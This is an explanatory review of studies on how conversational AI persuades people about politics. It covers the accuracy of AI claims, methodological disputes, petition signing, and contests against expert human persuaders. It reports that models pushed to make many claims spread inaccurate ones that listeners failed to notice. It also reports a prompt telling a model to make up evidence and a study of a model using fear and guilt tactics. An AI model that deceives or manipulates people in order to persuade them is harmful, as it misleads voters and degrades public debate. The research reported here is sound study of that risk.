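The accepted version of the article revised the figures for the most persuasive conversations to 22.5 claims, 30.0 per cent of them inaccurate, which gives 6.8 inaccurate claims. Participants in these conversations thus received about seven times as many inaccurate claims as average, but also about three times as many accurate ones (15.5 compared with 4.7).

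The estimate of 15.9 pp is only slightly higher than the 15.5 pp that GPT-4.5 achieved with the information prompt, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personalization. A good commercial model with a paragraph of instructions nearly reached the maximum. With that prompt, GPT-4.5 also made almost as many claims, and almost the same share were inaccurate. A campaign could therefore spread this much misinformation without training a model or intending to deceive anyone.

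### Whether false claims persuade

Persuasive models might make more false claims because false claims are persuasive. An invented statistic can support an argument better than any real one. Alternatively, the false claims could be a by-product of making many claims.

Study 2 directly tested whether telling the large Llama model to make up evidence made it more persuasive. In this test, 961 people talked with a version that had the information prompt, and 1,840 talked with a version whose prompt described it as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and told it to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. The second version was 0.73 pp less persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.74 pp less to 0.28 pp more), so the instruction to make up evidence brought little or no benefit.

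The test is weaker evidence about lies themselves, because the prompt hardly changed the model's accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points, which is half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with twenty claims. With so small an increase, the test could have missed the effect of even very persuasive lies. The model may have ignored the instruction, or it may already have been making things up under the ordinary information prompt.

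The researchers also compared all the combinations of model, prompt and training, using the equation

average opinion change = *a* + *b* × total claims + *c* × inaccurate claims

If the total number of claims stays the same, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. So *c* is the change in persuasion from that replacement, and *b* is the effect of adding an accurate claim.

| Conversations | Adding an accurate claim, *b* (pp) | Replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one, *c* (pp) |
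|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Study 1, second conversation | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Study 2 | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

Inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than accurate ones in any of the four estimates, and they were significantly less persuasive in two. In Study 3, an inaccurate claim added almost nothing to the persuasive effect (0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 pp). But the researchers did not assign inaccurate claims at random. The large negative figure for the first conversation of Study 1 probably reflects the very small models in that round, which got facts wrong and were also poor persuaders for other reasons. Grok-3 may have had a similar influence in Study 3, since it made the most inaccurate claims and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

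*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reached a somewhat different conclusion, using a similar two-stage procedure to check claims by both AI and human persuaders. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. If only accurate claims persuaded people, including inaccurate ones should have made the prediction worse. The researchers found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Thirteen groups are few for such a comparison, especially as persuaders who make more claims usually make more accurate ones too.

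The two studies therefore differ on whether inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones, but neither found that inaccurate claims persuade better. If inaccurate claims add nothing, a model could drop them and remain just as persuasive. If every claim, accurate or not, adds 0.30 pp, the average slope in the 2025 experiments, dropping 6.6 inaccurate claims would reduce the effect from 15.9 pp to about 14 pp.

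### Running out of good facts

David Rand, a senior author on the 2025 study, offered an explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025). He said that lies are not more compelling than the truth, but that a persuader who needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and have to use worse ones.

The figures from Study 3 fit this explanation. With the other prompts, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made about 9.4 claims per conversation, of which about 7.4 were accurate. With the information prompt it made 27.8, of which about 17.3 were accurate. The 18.4 extra claims thus included about 9.9 accurate ones, or 54 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of the claims it made without being pushed. The same rough calculation for all four models gives:

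| Model | Extra claims with the information prompt | Accurate share of the extra claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.9 | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18.4 | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 28% |

The more claims a model added, the less accurate the additions were. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. But one would expect this pattern if models used their most reliable facts first, or if the extra claims were true but too obscure for the checker to confirm.

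On this account, the conflict is between accuracy and the number of claims, and it should be weaker for models that know more or check their facts better. Several results support this. Larger chat-tuned models were both more accurate and more persuasive. Their accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, from 40 per cent for the smallest Qwen to 74 per cent for the largest Llama. The developer's post-trained version of Qwen1.5-72B was also more persuasive and more accurate than the researchers' own version. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, and 72 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-4o.

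The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made nearly nine claims per conversation in 2026, about as many as the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made without the information prompt. About 96 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent of GPT-4o's. The two experiments used different issues, and their checkers may not have been equally strict, but the 18-point difference suggests that a model can now make this many claims with few errors. The comparison does not show whether accuracy would stay as high at thirty or forty claims per conversation.

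### What listeners noticed

Inaccuracy is more of a problem because people mostly failed to recognise it and distrust the persuader. In the study with expert persuaders, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Errors by the automatic checker would weaken the correlation somewhat, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one.

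Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In the 2025 results, more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate when it had the information prompt, yet participants' average agreement that they had learned a lot was 75 out of 100, compared with 66 when it had another prompt.

This is not surprising, since people can hardly judge an unfamiliar statistic without looking it up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* concluded that if listeners cannot filter out false claims, accuracy will depend on the people who train, instruct and supervise the models. Those people's choices could make public argument more or less truthful than it is now, because human persuaders make inaccurate claims too. Some models in that study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far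 less accurate.

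## Publication, correction and disputes over method, from December 2025

Science published the study on 4 December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Nature published a companion paper by Lin and colleagues, who instructed chatbots to argue for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 5,800 people took part in those experiments, and another 500 talked with a chatbot about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. David Rand worked on both papers, and many commentators discussed them together, which made their results easy to confuse.

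### How scholars and the press read the results

Alongside the article, Science published *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in which Lisa Argyle (2025) called AI "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue". Argyle had led the 2024 experiments that found conversation no more persuasive than a written message, but she did not reopen that dispute.

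The phrase "average political issue" matters to her argument because, she wrote, people change their minds fairly easily about policies they rarely think about but hold on to party loyalties, voting choices and strongly moral views. Lin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their chatbots moved opinions of candidates several points less than opinions of policies, and improved a candidate's rating only among people who had initially opposed that candidate. The chatbots were also less persuasive when they discussed a candidate's personality instead of policies.

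Argyle was more worried about misinformation than about persuasion itself. She wrote that people in both studies were just as likely to be persuaded by false claims as by true ones. The British evidence is less clear, since inaccurate claims were significantly less persuasive in two of the four estimates.

The press was more excited. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* suggested that chatbots might replace door-knocking and phone banks, and said they can sway voters' choices. However, only Lin and colleagues had studied opinions of candidates, and they found smaller effects. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, reported that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, while the leading models in the British study moved opinions of policies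 by about 10 points.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) said that AI's most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. But the researchers had compared models, prompts and training methods, not individual arguments, so a model could have persuaded people through its accurate claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a comment in Nature, warned that chatbots make more errors when they support right-wing positions, a finding from Lin and colleagues.

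A referee of the companion paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, offered a more hopeful reading. In the reports that Nature published, the referee noted that the chatbots had been polite and fairly accurate, and asked whether readers might find this "mildly reassuring" compared with cable news and social media. AI could also make it easier for people who pay little attention to politics to find accurate information.

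### 76,977 responses from 42,357 people

On 4 February 2026, Science corrected the article's number of participants from 76,977 to 42,357. The larger figure was the number of responses. Hackenburg and colleagues had given both figures in the methods section of their accepted manuscript, but only the larger one in the abstract and main text. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) repeated the larger figure as "nearly 77,000 UK participants". Argyle had avoided the mistake by counting surveys instead of people.

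The two figures also imply that many people took part more than once. Study 1 had 29,560 participants, so the two later studies added at most 12,797 new people, but they collected 47,417 responses. If nobody took the same study twice, 34,620 of those responses (73 per cent) came from people who had already taken part in an earlier study.

Taking part in more than one study does not bias the estimated effects, because the computer randomly assigned people again in each study. Someone who had talked with GPT-4o in Study 1 was no more likely than anyone else to be in the control group in Study 2. Earlier persuasion could have altered a person's starting opinion, but the researchers measured that opinion again before each conversation. People were also unlikely to get the same topic twice, since the later studies used 697 statements.

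Repeat participation hardly affects the precision of the estimates either. The researchers analysed the two conversations in Study 1 separately, so each person normally counts once in the estimates for a single study. People count more than once only in averages across studies. If each person contributes *m* responses, the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor of roughly

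1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*₁ × *r*₂

where *r*₁ is the correlation between the same person's answers, after adjusting for their initial opinions, and *r*₂ is the correlation between the treatments they received. Because of the fresh random assignment, *r*₂ is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1 even if people answer very consistently.

The correction matters more for how widely the results apply. They come from 42,357 people, some of whom were counted two or three times, and people who took part repeatedly may differ from those who took part once. Most participants in the later studies had already talked with a persuasive AI.

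### Saying what the researchers want to hear

A common worry about survey experiments is that participants guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. A control group does not remove this effect, because only participants in the treatment group have heard an argument they could pretend to accept. The models were instructed to hide their goal, but a participant who has just read several arguments for net zero can easily guess it.

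At the end of every study, the researchers told participants that they had been measuring whether AI could persuade people about politics. Nearly three-quarters of the responses in Studies 2 and 3 came from repeat participants, who had probably read this explanation. If knowing the purpose strongly influenced people's answers, the effect of the same model should have changed between studies. But the August 2024 release of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.43 pp in Study 1, 8.55 pp in Study 2 and 8.62 pp in Study 3. This indirect check is imperfect because the statements changed after the first round and newcomers may have guessed the purpose anyway.

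Differences between models are harder to explain as politeness. Participants did not choose their model, and the largest Llama moved opinion seven times as far as the smallest Qwen. If people had agreed with whatever the AI argued to be polite, the two effects should have been similar. The smallest model may have argued so badly that participants could not tell what its aim was, but that cannot explain the differences among the leading models.

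These results suggest that participants' wish to please the researchers accounts for only a small part of the effect, but they cannot show how small. The researchers could have tested this directly by telling a random half of participants the purpose in advance and comparing the two halves.

Participants also gave their final ratings immediately after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh, so the ratings measured immediate effects. Some of the change remained a month later, more than one would expect if participants had only been polite. A referee of the companion paper objected that a rating is not behaviour and asked for evidence on actions such as voting or donating.

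### Paid volunteers

The same referee pointed out that people who choose to talk with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than most voters. In a real campaign, distraction, cynicism and reluctance could reduce the effect. The referee was discussing Lin and colleagues' American participants, but the Institute's British participants had also signed up for paid surveys. They had been given a consent form that mentioned AI and had passed a writing test, so the sample probably contained few people who would have ignored the arguments.

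Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that their sample did not represent the British population. They replied that weighting it by age, sex and education made little difference, and that earlier research had found that treatment effects among online workers correlated strongly with those in nationally representative samples. They inferred that comparisons, such as between two prompts, probably hold for the wider public even if the size of each effect does not.

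This is a good defence of the comparisons but a weaker one of the figure of about 10 percentage points for leading models, because weighting by age or education cannot correct for any unusual willingness among participants to listen to an AI. The experiments also did not test whether people would hold such conversations without being paid.

### The choice of issues

Argyle's distinction between easy and difficult opinions applies to the British statements. Filtering out YouGov topics about named people excluded opinions of party leaders and candidates, which are among the hardest to change. Many of the remaining topics, such as water infrastructure, court backlogs and the digital skills gap, rarely dominate an election.

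The researchers replied that few studies have covered so many issues, and the list also included immigration, the cost of living and support for Ukraine. In the Yale experiments, models also changed opinions on much-debated American policies such as the minimum wage, so AI can change minds about prominent policies as well as obscure ones. Neither result shows that it can change party loyalties, so Argyle's narrower conclusion stands.

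A more specific concern is that choosing statements with moderate public support made opinions easier to move. The researchers applied this rule to the ten original statements but not to the other 697. Among participants who also answered the follow-up a month later, GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.80 pp in the first conversation and 8.99 pp in the second, which used the larger set. The rule therefore did not noticeably inflate the results.

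### What the control group did

The control conversations took about as much effort as the persuasive ones. In the first round of Study 1, control participants wrote an average of 6.8 messages, and those in persuasive conversations wrote 6.9, so tiredness or the novelty of chatting with an AI can hardly explain the difference in opinion.

However, the control group did not spend that time thinking about the political issue, so the persuasive effect includes any change that comes from discussing a policy for nine minutes, even with a neutral partner. The experiments did not include a control conversation that gave balanced information about the same policy, which would have separated the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussion. The small effect of the weakest models suggests that discussion alone changes opinion very little.

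Balanced information would also be closer to what people hear in an election, when messages come from several sides. A referee of the companion paper doubted that a shift of two or three points would matter in a national election full of competing messages. The British experiments measured the effect of one uncontested conversation, and an opposing conversation might cancel much of that effect.

This objection does not affect the comparisons between models or prompts, because every persuasive conversation was one-sided. Those comparisons also depend little on the control group. In Study 3, every model had the same baseline of 1,052 control participants. If their average opinion had by chance been one point too low, every model's effect would have been one point too high, but the differences between models would not have changed.

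### People who left

Another referee asked about dropout, because people who keep talking with an AI may be those most open to it. The British analysis included participants who stopped after the minimum two turns but gave a final opinion, so its results are not limited to people who had long discussions.

The remaining risk comes from people who left without giving a final opinion. The rate varied significantly between models:

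| Group | Study | Left without a final opinion | Effect as reported (pp) | Effect if leavers did not change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1 | 3.1% | – | – |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 10.6% | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 405B | 1 | 2.6% | 8.70 | 8.46 |
| Control group | 2 | 1.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 4.9% | 11.44 | 10.98 |
| Control group | 3 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 4.5% | 9.05 | 8.73 |
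| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 3.0% | 11.76 | 11.42 |

(In Studies 2 and 3, the dropout rates for models include conversations with the reward model, while the effects do not.)

For the last column, the researchers filled in each missing final opinion with the person's initial one (imputation). This lowered most effects by a few tenths of a percentage point and hardly changed the comparisons. The gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 1.59 to 1.58 pp, and the gain from personalization from 0.43 to 0.41 pp.

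The assumption may be too generous, because an annoyed participant might have moved away from the model's position before leaving. Suppose that everyone who left GPT-4.5 in Study 2 would have moved 20 points in the wrong direction. The effect would then be

0.951 × 11.44 − 0.049 × 20 ≈ 9.9 pp

Most of the effect remains even in this extreme case. Dropout matters more for the small gain from personalization. In Study 3, 3.6 per cent of people left personalized conversations and 3.0 per cent left the others, a statistically significant difference that could account for part of that gain. Dropout is less of a concern when comparing prompts, since it did not differ significantly between them in any study.

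### What outsiders can check

The researchers published their aggregated data, analysis code and pre-registered plans on two public websites. The supplement contains the full prompts, the survey questions and the number of people in each group. Other researchers can use this material to repeat the calculations, compare them with the plans and try other statistical methods. They can also repeat the experiment on new participants with the same prompts and the open Llama and Qwen models. Repeating it with the commercial models requires their developers to keep the old versions available.

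The conversations are not public. Hackenburg and colleagues cite participants' privacy and direct readers to the project's website for current information about access. Participants had explained their political opinions in their own words, and some may have revealed personal details. Releasing the conversations together with the changes in opinion would also give anyone the kind of data the researchers used to train their reward model, though the article does not mention this as a reason.

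Without the conversations, outsiders cannot count the factual claims again, or test the automatic fact-checker on models other than the one whose messages professionals checked. They also cannot look for arguments that are true but misleading, or see whether participants realised that the model was meant to persuade them. The findings about information and accuracy are therefore harder to verify than the persuasive effects, which depend only on random assignment and participants' ratings. Lin and colleagues were apparently more open, since a referee listed conversation transcripts among the supporting material for their paper.

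## From opinions to actions: petitions and donations, September 2025 to March 2026

The earlier 2025 experiments measured only people's opinions about policies. In September 2025 and March 2026, the institute's researchers tested whether a conversation with AI could also make people act. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, then gave participants a chance to donate to the organisations behind the petitions. The two pre-registered studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

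### What counted as signing

The computer assigned each participant one of eight petitions. For example, the Woodland Trust wanted governments to protect trees, the Electoral Reform Society wanted seats in parliament to match votes, and Refugee Action wanted asylum seekers to be allowed to work. Six of the petitions appeared in both studies. None of the petitions promoted a typically conservative cause, such as lower taxes, so the studies did not test whether AI can mobilise people for such causes.

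Each person went through these steps:

1. They rated their support for the petition and for its organisation on seven-point scales.
2. They talked with a model for two to ten turns. In the treatment groups, the model tried to get their signature without revealing that aim. In the control group, about a fifth of participants, it discussed fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.
3. They rated the petition and the organisation again.
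4. The survey asked whether they wished to sign. Anyone who did had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click "Sign this petition".

The researchers counted only people who completed all of the last step. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they would sign, and politeness is a less likely explanation because participants had to give a campaign group their name and email address. The form was short, though. Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as both a separate website and a pop-up window inside the survey, and a pop-up would have made signing even easier. They also passed the details on without storing them, so they presumably could not check for false names or spare email addresses.

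### More signatures, and a little more money

The conversations increased every kind of action that the researchers measured, but by very different amounts:

| Action | Study 1 (September 2025, 8,000 people) | Study 2 (March 2026, 9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Sending charity money to the petition's organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
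| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

An effect of one percentage point (pp) means one more signer in every hundred people. With groups this large, the 95 per cent confidence intervals can extend at most about 2.7 pp in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase from 12.8 to 19.7 pp. Between the studies, the researchers changed two petitions, several models and most of the prompts. The new prompts can't explain the whole increase, because one prompt, which told the model to give facts about the issue, was used in both studies, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16.2 pp.

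The effects on donations were smaller. In Study 1, participants received a bonus of between £0.50 and £4 and could donate any part of it. The conversations raised the average donation by £0.08, or by £0.12 among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. Choosing which charity received money cost participants nothing, because the alternative recipient was GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities.

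The clicking task produced the weakest result. Each click earned the organisation 3 pence, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7 pence. The effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded. Its p-value of 0.015 would also fail a strict correction for the six outcomes in Study 1, which would require a value below about 0.008.

Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. But they had paid their participants, as in 2025.

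The control conversation was again about another subject, so part of the effect may come simply from spending seven minutes on a cause and hearing a request to support it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a stricter comparison. Participants in Britain, the United States and India either discussed a policy with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that also argued for one side. Those who talked with the model were more likely to agree to sign a petition for the side it favoured, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups.

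This suggests that conversation wins more signatures than one-sided arguments alone. However, participants said only that they were willing to sign, anonymously, and the organisations were fictitious. The survey also offered people a petition that matched their final opinion, so anyone the model had persuaded got a chance to sign for the model's side that they would not otherwise have had.

### Did the conditions that changed opinions also win signatures?

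In Study 2, the conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations but increased signing by 19.7 pp. The researchers' central finding, though, concerns differences between conditions. Study 1 had fifteen conditions, combining five models with three kinds of prompt. One kind asked for facts about the issue, another asked for facts about the organisation, and the third was drawn at random from a set of 200. For each condition, the researchers calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing. If the same methods change minds and win signatures, conditions with larger effects on support should also have larger effects on signing.

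Conditions with larger effects on opinions did not reliably have larger effects on actions. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in Study 1 and 0.18 across the eight strategies of Study 2, and neither differed significantly from zero. Because these correlations compare conditions rather than people, they do not mean that someone's opinion of a petition has no bearing on whether they sign it.

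The two studies had only fifteen and eight conditions, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The standard formula gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79 respectively. If both studies measured the same underlying correlation, the combined estimate is 0.09, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.51. The data are therefore evidence against a close relationship between the two effects, but are compatible with a moderate one.

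Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) explains that relationships between effects on different outcomes are hard to estimate when the effects are small compared with the variation among individuals. Each condition in Study 1 had only about 430 people, so chance alone would make the estimated effects on signing vary with a standard deviation of around 2 pp. There may also have been few real differences between prompts, since the issue-information prompt raised signing by about 12 pp and the random prompts by about 13 pp.

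Study 2 had about 1,000 people per strategy, and the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would explain: the test statistic was 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 from chance alone. Roughly 1 − 7/22.4, or 69 per cent, of the variation therefore reflected real differences between strategies. With that much noise in the signing results, a true correlation of 0.5 between effects on opinion and effects on signing would appear as about 0.4, or less if the opinion results were noisy too. Noise weakens the evidence from Study 2 but does not fully account for it.

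An error in the opposite direction is also possible. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes how correlated measurement errors can make effects on two outcomes appear related when there are no true effects. In the petition studies, a condition that happened to be assigned more receptive people might have done better on both opinion and signing. That would have made the correlations too high, so it can't explain why they were close to zero.

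Participants' ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation also support the researchers' conclusion. Across conditions, these ratings correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 2) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The small number of conditions was therefore enough to reveal a strong relationship with opinion. Part of that relationship may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, because participants rated their learning and their support in the same survey.

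### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The researchers designed Study 2 to find out what does lead people to act. They gave the models eight strategies, most of them from psychological research on behaviour:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Choose freely among the seven other strategies | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
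| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to an intention and then a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | about +19* |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | about +19* |
| Anticipated regret | Make the person imagine regretting not having acted | about +19* |
| Impact information | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results | about +19* |
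| Issue information | Give new facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 |

\* Average of these four strategies, calculated from the overall effect.

Issue information was the least effective strategy for winning petition signatures, though it was among the best for changing opinions. The other seven strategies raised signing by about 20.2 percentage points on average, 4 points more than issue information did, with a margin of error of at most about 3.3 points on the difference. The researchers planned this comparison in advance for Study 2, after exploring the question in Study 1. Only Study 2 provides evidence that issue information did worse than other approaches, since in Study 1 it did about as well as the random prompts.

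Even the least effective strategy, issue information, had four-fifths of the average effect of the others. Effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, while effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. One explanation is that much of the increase in signing came from features that all the conversations shared, such as attention to the cause and a direct request. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to mobilising people with AI may be getting them to talk with it at all, rather than finding the right technique.

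The Google DeepMind research fits this explanation. Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in some conversations and gave it only the goal in others. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained such tactics when it was told to use them and 8.8 per cent when it was not, but participants' opinions and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

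If facts bring no special advantage in winning signatures, petition campaigns have less reason to push a model to make dozens of claims, the practice that reduced accuracy in 2025. Their conversations would not necessarily be more honest, because a model can arouse guilt or outrage without stating anything that a fact-checker could test.

Independent evidence also shows that opinions and actions respond to different messages. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested short texts on 3,493 British adults for the research organisation Social Change Lab. Each text presented protest rights in one of five ways, and a control group read about something unrelated. All five made attitudes towards protest rights more positive. Only texts showing that protest works increased the share of people who clicked through to a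 real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points. Those texts changed attitudes least. The pattern is similar to the one in the petition studies, although a click is a smaller step than a completed signature and the participants read fixed texts instead of talking with an AI.

### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of both. The conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. In this Study 1 comparison, supporters were those who rated their agreement above 5 out of 7.

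Suppose, for example, that fifty opponents and fifty supporters of a petition talk with a model that is good at giving facts. The opponents move from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale, which raises average support across the whole group by a full point, but they are now only neutral and none of them signs. Another model helps supporters who already rated the petition 7 decide to sign immediately. It gains twenty extra signatures without changing anyone's rating. The first model would look more persuasive than the second in a study of opinions, but less persuasive in a study of actions.

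The researchers found that supporters' limited room to move further up a seven-point scale did not account for the pattern. But their analysis of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory. It also divides people by an opinion they already held, and supporters may differ from other participants in ways that matter, such as interest in politics or trust in charities.

A campaign that needs to win over opponents can learn a good deal from the earlier experiments on opinion, but one that wants its sympathisers to write to an MP or give money may choose the wrong method if it relies on those experiments. The 2025 findings about model size, personalization and the advantage of conversation over written messages call for the same caution, because researchers established all of them by measuring opinions. Some may also hold for actions, but the petition studies did not test them. Those studies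 did show that AI can influence both opinions and actions, so the researchers who studied opinion were not wrong to treat it as an effective persuader.

### How much the actions cost

Signing a petition took a few lines of typing immediately after the conversation, and donations came from a small bonus that participants had just earned. Hackenburg and colleagues described these actions as relatively easy and called for research on harder ones, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. The institute later used donations and the impact-information strategy in a contest between AI and professional canvassers, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Neither petition study measured voting, which people usually have to do days or weeks after any conversation and without an on-screen form to prompt them.

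Being able to act immediately may have mattered a great deal. Someone who agrees with a petition but would normally forget about it can sign before their motivation fades. A campaign can create the same conditions for petitions and small donations by putting a link in the chat. But for actions that take time or planning, the effect would have to last until the person could act.

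## AI against expert human persuaders, October 2025 to May 2026

The institute's 2025 experiments compared AI models with one another and with control groups that heard no argument, so they could not show whether a skilled person would have done as well in the same conversation. Between October 2025 and May 2026, its researchers tested AI against paid volunteers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

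### Earlier tests against ordinary people

Until then, most studies had compared AI with untrained people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

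Without those facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human opponent. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 21.9 per cent higher with GPT-4, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 16.2 per cent lower to 77.3 per cent higher. With the facts, the odds were 81.2 per cent higher (26.0 to 160.7), which means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent (1.812 ÷ 2.812) of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

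In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-4 did not do significantly better with personal facts than without them (p = 0.07). The original article had also reported a significant difference here, because of a calculation error. The corrected result, unlike the original, is compatible with the tiny benefit of personalization in the British experiments.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for successful persuasion. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with either Claude or a human persuader, who tried to steer them towards an assigned answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9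 per cent with a human. Claude's lead was larger when the assigned answer was wrong, with quiz takers choosing it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with a human.

That lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, while the human persuaders' performance stayed steady. Compliance with Claude fell mainly when it argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the humans only at promoting wrong answers, and the researchers had to compare it with persuaders from the earlier experiment.

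Evidence on skilled humans was scarcer. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 per cent of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters judged who had won, which doesn't show whether they changed their own minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant overall difference between humans and language models. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results of those studies varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

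### How the contest worked

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four pre-registered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The people to be persuaded were 6,923 paid volunteers from Prolific, many of whom took part several times. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age, keeping the monarchy or returning museum objects to other countries.

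The platform opened for four hours at a time, with human persuaders and AI models online together. The computer randomly assigned each arriving participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control conversation with GPT-4o. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two sides took turns typing. The length limits and the ratings before and after the conversation were the same as in 2025. The median conversation about policy had six turns.

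The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader:

- Random lay people came from Prolific and received no preparation.
- Tournament winners were the best of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over three weeks and 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions.
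- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them.

The debaters had the advantage of choosing the ten policies. They and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. Someone as effective as AI would have earned £15 per conversation, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

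| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, conversation bonus, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, same bonus and prizes | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
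| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

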